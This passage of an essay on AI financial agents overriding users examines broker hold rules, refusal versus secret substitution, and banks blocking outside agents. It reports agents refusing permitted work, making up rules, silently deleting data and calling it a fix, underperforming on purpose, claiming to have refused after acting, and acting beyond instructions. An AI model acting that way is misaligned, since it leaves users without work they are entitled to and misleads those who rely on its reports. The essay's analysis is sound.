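4. Within two business days, it tells everyone authorised to trade on the account, and the customer's trusted contact, about the hold and the reason for it. It may leave out anyone who is unavailable or whom it reasonably suspects of the exploitation.
5. The hold expires after 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state agency or a court.

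A hold can therefore last at most 55 business days, or eleven weeks, unless an agency or court shortens or extends it. The firm must train its staff and keep records of its reasons for the hold. FINRA doesn't require firms to place holds, but it gives those that follow the procedure a safe harbour, which means the hold doesn't count as a breach of certain other FINRA rules.

The trusted contact comes from a companion rule, Rule 4512. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* explains that firms must make reasonable efforts to get the name of someone they can contact about a customer's account. That person can help a firm that is worried about the customer's health or possible exploitation, but gains no power to trade or make decisions for her.

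Rule 2165 doesn't cover a customer who is merely confused. If she is 80, has dementia and wants to put her savings into one coin, the broker can't use the rule to hold the sale unless it suspects that someone is exploiting her. FINRA has considered extending the rule to diminished capacity without exploitation, but it reported in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (January 2026) that it had not received enough comments to decide.

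### What the evidence on holds covers

There is more evidence about how brokers use these tools than about whether they work. In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. Among those who had not, 81% didn't recall anyone asking them to, and 49% were willing to name one. Many more customers would probably name a trusted contact if their brokers asked in a way they noticed.

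In FINRA's 2020 survey of firms, about 53% of respondents had been unable to resolve a case within the 25 business days then available. For cases that ran over, firms most often reported an average of 51 to 100 business days. Investigations by state agencies can take more than a year. A review that FINRA completed in the same period found the tools helpful and effective, but it relied on feedback from firms and other interested parties. It didn't compare customers' losses with and without holds, so it can't show how much money holds save or how often they stop a customer who was doing what she wanted.

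FINRA concedes that some investors may feel a hold intrudes on their autonomy more than it protects them, and that holds may make them miss investment opportunities. It says it can't estimate the size of these effects. In August 2026 it nevertheless asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to let it raise the maximum hold from 55 to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, in three steps of 30 business days. The same filing would allow a shorter delay for customers of any age when a firm suspects someone is defrauding them. FINRA first suggested five business days for this delay, then raised it to ten.

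The American Securities Association, a trade group, supports short delays but warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026). Its president objected to "months-long freezes" for people who have done nothing wrong. The group speaks for firms that would bear some of the costs, but the objection has merit. A healthy 66-year-old would be seriously harmed if she lost access to $40,000 for seven months because a manager misread her new friendship. FINRA replies that a firm can extend a hold only if, each time, it has pressed the authorities for an answer, received none, and still has grounds for its belief.

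### What an agent would be missing

An AI agent that held an order on its own initiative would copy the most visible part of this procedure and leave out most of the rest.

| Part of the procedure | A broker under Rule 2165 | A user's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer | Usually an inference from messages and orders |
| Who decides | A supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer | The model, within seconds |
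| Who is told | Account holders and the trusted contact | The user, if the agent mentions it |
| Review | Staff start one immediately | None, unless the developer provides it |
| Outside check | A state agency or court can end the hold | None |
| Time limit | 15 business days at first, 55 at most | None, unless the developer sets one |
| Records | Reasons, notices and the name of whoever approved the hold | A log, in which the stated reason may not be the real one |

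A developer could easily add a time limit and a proper record, and could employ people to review holds. It would be much harder to give the agent a good branch manager's years of acquaintance with the customer and chance to talk to her in person. An agent with long access to her account may know her spending better than any manager. But it has never seen her lose her way to the counter, or heard her joke about a purchase that looks bizarre on paper.

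The agent can notice something and ask about it, but it should therefore leave any hold of more than a few hours to the broker, which has the staff and the legal procedure for one. As with a suspected scam, the agent shouldn't pass its concern to the broker without her permission.

### Signs in messages and accounts

An agent that reads a user's messages and sees her payments has a lot of information for guessing at her mental condition, but almost every sign of impairment has an innocent explanation.

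| Possible cause | What the agent might see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | She pays the same bill twice and asks about it again an hour later | The company's website showed an error the first time |
| Mania | Little sleep, several new projects and a run of large purchases | A new baby and a new business |
| Intoxication | Garbled messages at midnight | Dyslexia, or a small keyboard on a moving train |
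| Compulsive gambling | Deposits that grow after each loss | A rich user who enjoys betting and can afford it |
| Youth | Questions about algebra homework at 4 p.m. | A parent or a teacher |

A change in the user's behaviour is better evidence than a difference between her and other people. Paying a bill twice means little in someone who has always been disorganised, and more in a retired accountant who never did it before this spring. Even such a change is evidence of a condition, which is not the same as incapacity. Someone diagnosed with dementia may fully understand the order she places today. A compulsive gambler may understand the odds very well and still be unable to stop, so a barrier she sets up herself suits her better than an agent's assessment of her capacity.

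The likely cause also determines what a delay could achieve. A drunk user will probably be sober by morning, so waiting a few hours may restore her ability to decide. A user with dementia won't improve overnight, so waiting helps only if someone uses the time to explain the decision or to reach her when she is thinking most clearly.

Youth differs from the other four because the law mostly uses a fixed age. A 17-year-old may understand a coin better than her father does and still be too young to open a brokerage account. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to adjust its behaviour if there are explicit or implicit signs that it is talking to a minor, but to avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. The algebra question would be inconclusive, but a user's statement that she starts ninth grade on Monday would be enough reason to adjust.

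### How well ChatGPT guesses ages

OpenAI has built the best-known system of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she is active and how long her account has existed. If it estimates that she may be under 18, ChatGPT moves her to a version for teenagers with less graphic and sexual content, even if she gave an adult's date of birth. She keeps her account, and an adult can reverse the change by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

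OpenAI gives no error rate there. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were wrongly put in teen mode and disliked having to prove their age. The rate of this second kind of error is not public.

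A developer can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict, so it has presumably chosen to misclassify more adults. That is defensible because a misclassified adult loses some content and can get it back with a selfie. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if a broker used the prediction to freeze accounts, because the adult would lose access to her money.

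Far fewer users are manic than are minors, so most flags for mania would be false, as with scams. Suppose a detector catches 88% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else (the 2% is invented). If one user in nine is a minor, about 85% of its flags for minors will be right. If one user in 500 is manic in a given week, only about one in twelve of its flags for mania will be right. Mania is also much harder to confirm than age, because a selfie can't settle whether someone is manic.

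### A shop lease after two nights awake

Suppose a user normally spends about $400 a week through her agent. At 3 a.m. one Thursday, she has it order a $1,200 telescope and a $2,500 camera. She then tells it to pay a $15,000 deposit on a shop, and mentions that she hasn't slept since Tuesday and has never had so many good ideas.

OpenAI's example of the sleepless traveller, whose agent lists no flights, suggests that the agent should stop helping with all of this. The English test suggests taking each order separately. She can return the telescope and the camera within 30 days, so the agent could buy both and tell her the last date for a refund. The deposit isn't refundable, and the lease commits her to $2,500 a month for three years, or $90,000. That is the decision to ask about:

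> The $15,000 isn't refundable, and the lease commits you to $90,000 in rent over three years. How would you pay the rent if the shop made nothing for the first six months?

The agent hasn't asked about her health, and she doesn't have to disclose it. The agent should pay if she answers that she has $60,000 set aside, her sister will run the shop, and she is awake because of a newborn. It should also pay if she gives a sensible answer without saying why she is awake.

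Suppose she replies instead that the shop can't fail and that she will take the deposit back if she changes her mind. Her confidence alone is little evidence that she can't decide for herself, since many founders are just as confident. But the agent has just told her that the deposit isn't refundable. It should say so again in plainer words, because the misunderstanding may be the agent's fault. If she still insists that she can have the money back, the agent has specific evidence that she isn't understanding or retaining a fact the decision depends on.

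The agent can then ask when the landlord needs the money. If the answer is Monday, the user loses nothing by sleeping first, and she may well agree to wait. If she refuses, holding the payment until noon would be soft paternalism, provided that the agent tells her about the hold, explains why, and reminds her that she can pay through her bank. The hold should end as soon as she can say what she is committing herself to, even if the agent still thinks the shop is a terrible idea.

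This approach will miss some people. A user in a manic episode might give a fluent answer about the rent, sign the lease, and be horrified a month later. A psychiatrist who met her might recognise the episode, but the agent has only her words. To catch her, the agent would have to treat sleeplessness and high spirits as proof of incapacity, and then it would also stop the mother with the newborn. A user who knows she has such episodes can better protect herself by telling the agent, while she is well, which signs to watch for and whom to call.

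### A person the user has named

By late 2026 at least one large AI product let users name such a person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that the company began offering to adults in May. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds that the user may be talking about harming herself in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact and encourages her to reach out first. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time.

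This has several things that an agent acting alone lacks, including consent in advance, a human decision and a second person who knows the user. But OpenAI limited it to self-harm, so it would not alert a user's brother if she tried to spend her savings at 3 a.m. If she trades through an American broker, she may have named him as a contact there too, but her agent may not know that he exists.

Extending the feature to money would raise harder questions. Few people object to a friend being told that they may be suicidal, but many would not want a brother to hear about a telescope purchase. Relatives may also want the money themselves, which is why brokers can choose not to notify a contact they suspect. A sensible version would let the user choose the contact and which kinds and amounts of payment trigger a message, and would show her the message before sending it.

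The alerts also have to work. OpenAI's adult feature builds on its alerts for parents of teenagers, which Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested in 2026. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written by a member of the group, describes testers who posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent and talked about self-harm, or about hiding an eating disorder, for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The dispute is unresolved, and it doesn't directly concern the adult version. Still, a user who relies on an alert that is never sent may be worse off than one who asked her brother to call every evening.

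### Profiling, privacy and access

The most serious objection is that this approach treats people as suspects because of who they are. Rule 2165 puts every customer over 65 in the same category as adults with an impairment, though most 66-year-olds manage their money perfectly well. Defenders can reply that age only makes a customer eligible for a hold, and that the firm still needs a reasonable belief that someone is exploiting her. That is a fair answer for a written rule that humans apply, but it is less reassuring for a model. The model may have learned from its training data that older people are easily confused, and may therefore treat a message as a sign of confusion when it would treat the same message from a 30-year-old as a joke.

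A diagnosis raises the same problem. If a user mentions that she has bipolar disorder and her agent then questions every large purchase, she will regret telling it, and other users will learn not to mention their own diagnoses. A developer can test for this by giving the agent the same orders and the same answers to its questions, changing only the stated age or diagnosis. If the agent asks more questions when the user's stated age is 75, it is responding to her age. The extra questions seem justified when the user has asked the agent to take her diagnosis into account, because they are then part of the help she wanted.

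Critics also object on grounds of privacy. To notice signs of dementia, an agent has to compare months of a user's messages, and a note reading "possible cognitive decline" could do her lasting damage if an insurer or a relative saw it. Deleting all the records would protect her privacy, but then she couldn't find out why the agent placed a hold, so she couldn't challenge it. The agent can largely avoid this conflict by recording what happened instead of a diagnosis. A note such as "She said three times that the deposit was refundable" is enough to justify a short hold, and she can dispute what the note says.

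Loss of access may be the worst harm, because the people most likely to face a hold often have the fewest alternatives. A user with poor sight or a tremor may rely on her agent for all her banking, so an agent that stops working for her blocks more than one purchase. Article 12 also specifically protects disabled people's equal right to control their own financial affairs. FINRA's guidance offers a partial remedy, since a firm that restricts an account must still let through legitimate payments, such as regular bills. An agent that doubts one order should likewise hold only that order and keep paying the rent and buying groceries.

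## Refusing a lawful instruction or substituting another action

Suppose the user repeats her $40,000 cryptocurrency order after hearing the warning, and nothing suggests that she is confused or deceived. An agent that still doesn't do what she asked is overriding her. It can do so in four ways, which differ mainly in what she can do next.

| Act | What happens to the $40,000 order | What she can do next |
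|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The agent tells her that it won't place the order. | Place it in the broker's app |
| Partial completion with disclosure | It sells the index funds, then tells her that it won't buy the coin. | Buy the coin herself with the cash |
| Open substitution | It buys $4,000 of the coin and tells her so. | Order the other $36,000 at the new price |
| Secret substitution or deliberate underperformance | It buys $4,000 and reports $40,000, or it offers a price no seller would accept and blames the market. | Nothing, because she doesn't know |

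If she can use the app, an open refusal delays her by a few minutes. Partial completion can be worse, because if the agent makes the sale but won't buy the coin, she may owe tax and is left with cash she never wanted. Agents sometimes leave people in this position by accident. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when not to act, and seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. An agent that objects to part of an order should say so before the first step it can't undo, and let the user decide whether she still wants the rest. Partial completion works better when the parts are independent, as when she asks the agent to pay five bills and buy the coin.

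The agent can propose buying $4,000 and wait for an answer without substituting anything, but buying first and telling her afterwards makes her decision for her, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows without her agreement. Acting on a guess is easier to defend when the agent can't do what she asked. Suppose she tells it to renew her travel insurance, but the insurer's website is down, her cover ends at midnight and she isn't answering. Buying a similar policy she can cancel for free is an attempt to carry out her wish, and the agent should tell her at once.

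After an open refusal, she can argue, correct a mistake the agent has made about her, or place the order herself. If the agent hides its refusal and she believes it has bought $40,000 of the coin, she has no reason to do any of this. She will also base later decisions on a false balance. If the coin triples, she may quit her job because she thinks she has $120,000.

If the coin collapses instead, the secret purchase will have saved her a lot of money, and she may be glad of it. But she will then have to wonder which of her other orders the agent changed.

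### Telling failure from sabotage

Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to detect because it looks like ordinary failure. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines to help, a standard Anthropic itself fell short of five months after publishing the document.

During the first two days after it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic applied hidden limits to some requests about developing advanced language models, according to iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). It didn't warn users or pass their requests to another model. The possible methods included changing users' prompts and steering the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped them on 10 June, and its representative Edwin Arbus later called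 them a mistake. Blocked requests now produce a visible message.

These limits weren't paternalistic, because Anthropic wasn't trying to protect users from their own choices, but they show how secrecy harms users. A researcher who got a poor answer had no way of knowing she should try another company's model.

In November 2026, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Levytam (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* that Anthropic denied training it to do so and blamed some of the reports on excessive caution. Arbus explained that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it could do.

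The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that he alleged Claude had agreed to keep members' stated skin-tone preferences, then deleted them and described the change as a fix. A member who had asked for "light skin and blue eyes" allegedly lost both preferences. Nobody appears to have confirmed this independently, and Kozloski found the problem by asking a rival company's model to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which was a leading question. The preferences also concern other people, so the choice isn't purely self-regarding. If the account is accurate, though, an open refusal would have let Keeper's staff decide what to do weeks earlier.

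### Guide dogs that disobey

The best-known example of justified disobedience is the guide dog. If a blind handler tells her dog to go forward and a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should sometimes disobey too, because a teammate that can only obey contributes less than one that notices what others miss. The argument uses a five-step model that Mirsky developed with the computer scientist Peter Stone.

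| Step | The dog at the crossing | The agent with the $40,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Know the standing goals | Keep the handler safe | Protect her savings, or help her get rich? |
| Interpret the instruction | Go forward | Sell the funds and buy the coin |
| Infer the plan behind it | Cross the road | A gamble, or something she has planned for years? |
| Check the plan against the goals | The car would injure her | She may lose most of the money, as she knows |
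| Mediate | Stand still until the car has passed | Explain, suggest an alternative or ask |

Interpreting the instruction carries over easily to finance, since the user's order is more precise than a handler's "forward". Mediation carries over too, and an agent can do it better than a dog because it can tell the user what it has noticed about the coin. A dog that could tell its handler about the car would seldom need to disobey, because she would stop on her own.

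The other three steps are weaker. Nearly every guide dog handler wants to avoid traffic, and handlers know that the dog will sometimes refuse to move. Savers disagree more about how much to risk, so protecting the user's savings is a standing goal only if she has made it one. The agent can guess at the plan behind her order, but it should ask her whether the guess is right.

The consistency check changes most between the two cases. A collision would defeat almost any reason for crossing the road, but the chance of a large loss is part of the gamble the buyer wants to make. The agent will therefore find a conflict with her aims only if it has already assumed that she shouldn't gamble. The check still works if nobody can resell the coin, but then the agent can simply tell her it can't be resold.

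Mirsky allows the agent to override a command as a last resort, but this is safe only if the agent has got all the earlier steps right. A guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car will cross the same road with its handler once the car has gone. But a volatile cryptocurrency will still be volatile tomorrow, so an agent that refuses to buy it for that reason has no natural point to stop refusing.

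Mirsky recognises much of this difficulty. Disobedience is most common in navigation, where goals are clear, rules are well defined and sensors give immediate feedback. In surgery, education and mental health, goals are complex and feedback is sparse or late, which makes disobedience riskier and favours designs that err towards compliance. Investing seems closer to the second group, because a good purchase may lose money for years and a foolish one may pay off. Mirsky also suggests starting with systems whose objectives fully match those of their human teammates and whose limits are clearly defined. A brokerage agent can't assume such a match when it is unsure of the user's attitude to risk.

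One of Mirsky's examples shows how easily helpful disobedience becomes paternalism. A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. She may have clicked the wrong button, but she may also be quoting a badly drafted contract word for word. If she is and doesn't notice the change, she will sign something she didn't write. The checker could instead flag the error again before she sends the document.

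### Who may overrule a refusal

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask when a person should be able to override a machine's refusal. They want a machine to give its reasons when it refuses, and a user who overrides it to show that she has the authority and accepts liability. She should be able to override a refusal if the command endangers only her, but not if it endangers bystanders, because they haven't accepted the risk.

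Under that rule, the agent may refuse the cryptocurrency order once but must place it if she insists. This is almost the same as warn-then-comply, except that she has to insist after a refusal instead of answering a question.

Yet Slavkovik and colleagues also say that a blind owner shouldn't be able to command a robot guide dog to walk into the path of a car, although the owner is the person in danger. The two positions are consistent if the right to override covers risks that the user knows about. The owner can't see the car and has no time to hear about it and reconsider, whereas the investor has had the facts and plenty of time.

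### What tests of refusal measure

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). So in this test, most agents were more likely to act when they should have held back than the reverse.

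The 19.4% of action tasks that models failed aren't all wrongful refusals, since an agent also fails if it attempts the task and makes a mistake. The benchmark also treats stopping as correct in some high-stakes tasks, so an agent could lose marks for carrying out a large order too readily. And because asking a question counts the same as refusing, the scores don't show whether an agent would comply once the user answered.

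The most useful result here is that agents sometimes left unclear or misreported whether they had acted. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took no critical action but neither refused nor asked for clarification, so a user might reasonably conclude that they had done the job. In another 2.6%, agents acted and then claimed to have refused. These figures don't show that the agents intended to deceive, but either kind of report would leave the cryptocurrency buyer wrong about what she owned.

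*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing paternalism. It measured how well 25 chat models supported their users' agency, with 500 simulated messages for each of six behaviours. For one behaviour, the simulated user held a strange but harmless value that conflicted with an ordinary benefit such as money. For example, a user who loves palindromes might take the lower of two salaries because its digits read the same backwards. Another model then graded whether the assistant helped with the choice or steered the user towards the ordinary benefit.

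The average score was 42.1%, where a higher score means less steering. Meta's models averaged 56.2% and Anthropic's 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although Anthropic's models scored highest across all six behaviours. The percentages are points on a marking scheme, so they don't measure how often a model steered users. The results suggest that some models argue with odd preferences, but they can't show whether an agent would refuse to act on them, because the models had no tools and each conversation lasted one turn.

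Developers' own figures on over-refusal mostly concern subjects other than paternalism. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, according to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused legitimate cybersecurity work in Claude Code more often than its predecessor had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports that it rarely refused benign requests. As an agent, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models tested, but it also refused malicious ones least often. A model that refuses fewer legitimate requests may also refuse fewer malicious ones, at least in these tests.

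Tools may also make models less likely to refuse. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that could use tools failed to refuse harmful requests more often, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. This result covers only harmful requests, though, and an agent that complies with those too often could still second-guess a user's lawful decisions about their savings.

Agents also abandon legitimate work for reasons unrelated to the user's welfare. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, according to iXBT's report on the company's system card. In repeated coding tests, it left achievable work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the surrounding software reduced the early stops.

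None of these tests isolates paternalistic refusal. *EEFA*'s autonomy score doesn't either, because it covers whether an agent stays within scope, seeks confirmation, lets the user intervene and escalates appropriately. A developer could adapt Liu and colleagues' paired design. The user would repeat her order after a warning in both versions, but her reply would show that she had understood the warning in only one. An agent would be overriding informed choices if it refused in both cases and ignoring a misunderstanding if it bought in both.

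### Declining to take part

An agent's refusal may seem less serious when compared to conscientious objection. According to this argument, the user has a right to manage her own money without interference, but no right to anyone's help. If a printer declines to print a novelist's book because he thinks paying for it will ruin her, she can take it to another printer. Similarly, an agent that openly declines the order leaves the user as free to buy the coin as she was before.

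But the printer, unlike the agent, never took on the job of carrying out his customer's decisions. It is also unclear whose conscience the refusal protects. In Slavkovik and colleagues' example of conscientious objection, an assistant refuses to help defraud other people by sending phishing emails. Buying the coin wrongs nobody, and the only person likely to lose money has agreed to the risk. A human broker might still say that he couldn't live with having helped her lose her savings, but a model probably has nothing comparable at stake.

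A developer's conscience is a better justification for refusing. A company may sincerely not want to profit from speculation, and it is entitled to build an agent that never trades cryptocurrency, just as a vegetarian restaurant is entitled not to serve steak. The refusal doesn't depend on a judgement about any particular customer, and people can find out about it before they sign up. But if the agent trades cryptocurrency for other customers and refuses one because it thinks she can't afford to lose the money, it is making a judgement about her welfare, which is paternalistic even if the company calls it conscience.

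Even a sincere objector has duties to the person he refuses to help. A doctor who won't provide a treatment is commonly expected to say so promptly and not to obstruct the patient's search for another. An agent that declines the order should likewise tell the user at once, point her to the broker's app, leave her funds where they are and carry on with her other tasks.

### When the agent is the only way in

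Slavkovik and colleagues mention a home robot that refuses to fetch its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. If he can walk to the fridge, the robot has only declined to help him drink. If he can't leave his bed and the robot brings him everything, it has decided for him that he won't drink. The refusal is the same in both cases, but it is comparable to conscientious objection only in the first.

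A brokerage agent can be in the same position. Suppose the user is blind, the broker's app doesn't work with her screen reader, and she trades by talking to her agent. She could telephone the broker on Monday, or ask her brother to place the order and let him see her finances. Neither is equivalent to the app a sighted customer can use. Refusing to help her amounts to stopping her unless she could place the same order herself in time, with reasonable effort and without having to explain it to someone else.

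Even if the agent refuses everyone on the same terms, a refusal would inconvenience the sighted customer for a few minutes but prevent the blind customer from trading at all. The agent usually can't tell which of them it is dealing with, and it shouldn't make people disclose a disability to get an order through. It is therefore safer to design refusals as though the user has no other way to place the order.

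Some people may come to depend even more closely on AI in devices that connect to their brains. For these devices, *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends a form of warn-then-comply in which the system proceeds once the user shows that she genuinely understands. That condition is sensible as long as the user doesn't have to agree with the agent to meet it.

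A guide dog's handler depends on it to detect cars she can't see, so she wants it to disobey when she is about to walk into one by mistake. That dependence doesn't mean she wants it to choose her destination. A blind investor may likewise want an agent to tell her what is on the screen and catch a misplaced zero, but not to decide how much risk she should take.

Developers can also let the customer place an order without the model's approval. The broker could offer a plain voice form that asks what to sell, what to buy and how much, reads the order back, and places it when she says yes, without a model judging whether the trade is wise. If the agent declined her order, it could open the form for her, giving her roughly the choice that other customers have in the app. A fraudster could also try to send her to the form, so the broker should apply the same fraud checks to it as to the app, and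 no stricter ones.

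## Liability and the incentive to be over-cautious

A company can have a financial reason to refuse the $40,000 cryptocurrency order even if the trade is good for the user on average. If it must compensate her for a mistake, a bad order costs it thousands of dollars, while a good one earns it only a fee.

In the decision model's illustrative example, an order is worth $2,000 to a user who means it, and the 5% of users who are mistaken lose $10,000 each. Suppose the company earns $20 per trade.

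| | User, without compensation | Company that owes her nothing | Company that repays her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an order she means | +$2,000 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Place a mistaken order | −$10,000 | +$20 | −$9,980 |
| Average for placing the order | +$1,400 | +$20 | −$480 |
| Refuse the order | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company that repays losses does best by refusing everyone. It would place an order only if the chance of a mistake were below 0.2%, although blocking the order makes sense for the user only when that chance is above 17%. Even if a warning leads 30% of mistaken users to withdraw, the company still loses an average of $330 per order. It will also warn too often about small things, because it loses nothing when warnings take up the user's time.

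A company that isn't liable for its customers' losses has the opposite incentive. It earns the same $20 from a mistaken order as from a good one, so a warning that stops an order only loses it the fee. Concern for reputation weakens both incentives, since customers may leave after a disastrous loss or after too many refusals, but a lost fortune is more likely to make the news than a refused trade.

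### The banks' restrictions and new terms

American banks faced this problem in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can fill in forms and make purchases. Some customers were giving outside agents their banking passwords. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said the bank would not give every outside agent access, and told customers who use such agents to understand the "liability transfer". The next day Rick Wurster, who runs the broker Charles Schwab, said it was blocking agents that tried to log in for clients (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*).

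Citi said on 16 October that outside agents could not log in to customers' accounts or transact on its digital platforms, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* cites a 22 October Axios report that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and Bank of America was restricting them. JPMorgan and Citi still let approved services read some account data, and Schwab was planning similar connections.

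Unnamed sources told Axios that some agents had appeared to act independently of customers' instructions or had contacted call centres. But Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* noted that there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. According to Digital Trends, Wurster told Bloomberg that Schwab was blocking major agents only ten to twenty times a week.

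Banks also changed their contracts. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website already made users responsible if an agent misinterpreted their instructions or exceeded its authority. Its new online banking agreement treats an outside agent's instructions as the customer's own. The agreement took effect on 27 October, according to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, though National Law Review gives the date as 1 January 2027. According to More, Citi's November terms go further. If an agent leaks a customer's password, Citi may treat anything anyone does with it as authorised by the customer, subject to applicable law.

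Wells Fargo chose not to block agents outright. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets the bank treat an agent's requests "as if they came directly from you" from 24 November. This extends a rule in the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had authorised, even transactions they didn't want, unless the law provided otherwise. But the bank also gave customers tools to limit what some of these people could do.

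### Four reasons for keeping agents out

The banks gave several reasons for their restrictions, and only one of them is clearly paternalistic.

Some restrictions are meant to stop agents from doing things customers never requested. These restrictions protect customers' decisions, but a complete block also stops the transactions they did request.

Security is a separate concern. An agent with a customer's password can do everything the customer can, and National Law Review notes that the bank can't tell the two apart or keep a separate record of what the agent did. A stolen password or a hijacked agent could harm the bank as well as the customer.

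Wurster also asked "who's liable?" if something goes wrong. A bank that blocks agents to avoid paying for their mistakes is protecting itself rather than the customer.

Banks say they are protecting customers who have chosen to delegate to AI agents. JPMorgan's spokeswoman said the bank does not let third parties log in with customers' credentials "because it is not safe", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. If a customer understands the risk and still wants her agent to pay her bills, blocking the agent for her sake is hard paternalism.

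These reasons overlap, but one can test them by imagining an agent that connects securely, stays within its instructions, and is insured against its errors. If a bank would still block it, liability and security can't be the reason. JPMorgan's policy is hard to explain by liability alone, because the bank blocks agents even though it makes customers responsible for them. It may doubt that a court would enforce its terms, or it may have other reasons.

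### Money in low-interest accounts

Critics say one such reason is that banks profit when customers leave money idle. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. On $20,000, that is $20 a year compared with at least $660. An agent could move the money automatically, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. In the payoff table, refusing earned the company nothing, but a bank that refuses a transfer makes money by keeping the low-interest deposit.

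Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial software company Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that this friction keeps cash where banks can lend it at higher rates. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). So the bank evidently accepts software moving customers' money when the software is its own.

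The banks have a reasonable reply. They can test and supervise their own tools, and Citi's customers take on no extra liability when they use its tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Pan reports that Charlie Scharf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, called the fear of losing deposits "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online. Lohrfink himself doesn't want AI to make transfers unsupervised. The banks' profit motive therefore doesn't refute their security argument, but it is a good reason not to let them alone decide how much friction customers need.

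### Permissions a customer can withdraw

The technology investor David Sacks proposed that banks support agents acting for their customers, through connections that make access easy to grant, limit and revoke. He gave American Express's connection to Muse as an example, according to The Blaze (2026). He considered read-only access a sensible interim step and urged caution about letting agents move money with a customer's credentials.

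Such permissions would address several of the banks' concerns by letting a bank identify the agent, enforce a spending limit, and log the agent's actions separately from the customer's. They would also make it easier to withdraw authority. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that under Wells Fargo's terms, a customer must keep proof that she revoked an agent's authority, and she remains responsible until the bank knows. The bank explains that customers can revoke authority outside its systems, where it can't always see them do so. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove she told her agent to stop but it carries on. If the bank had issued the permission, she could cancel it with the bank, which could then reject the agent's next request.

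Read-only access is enough for advice about spending, but someone who wants her agent to trade needs something like a signed payment mandate.

### An agent that pays ten times too much

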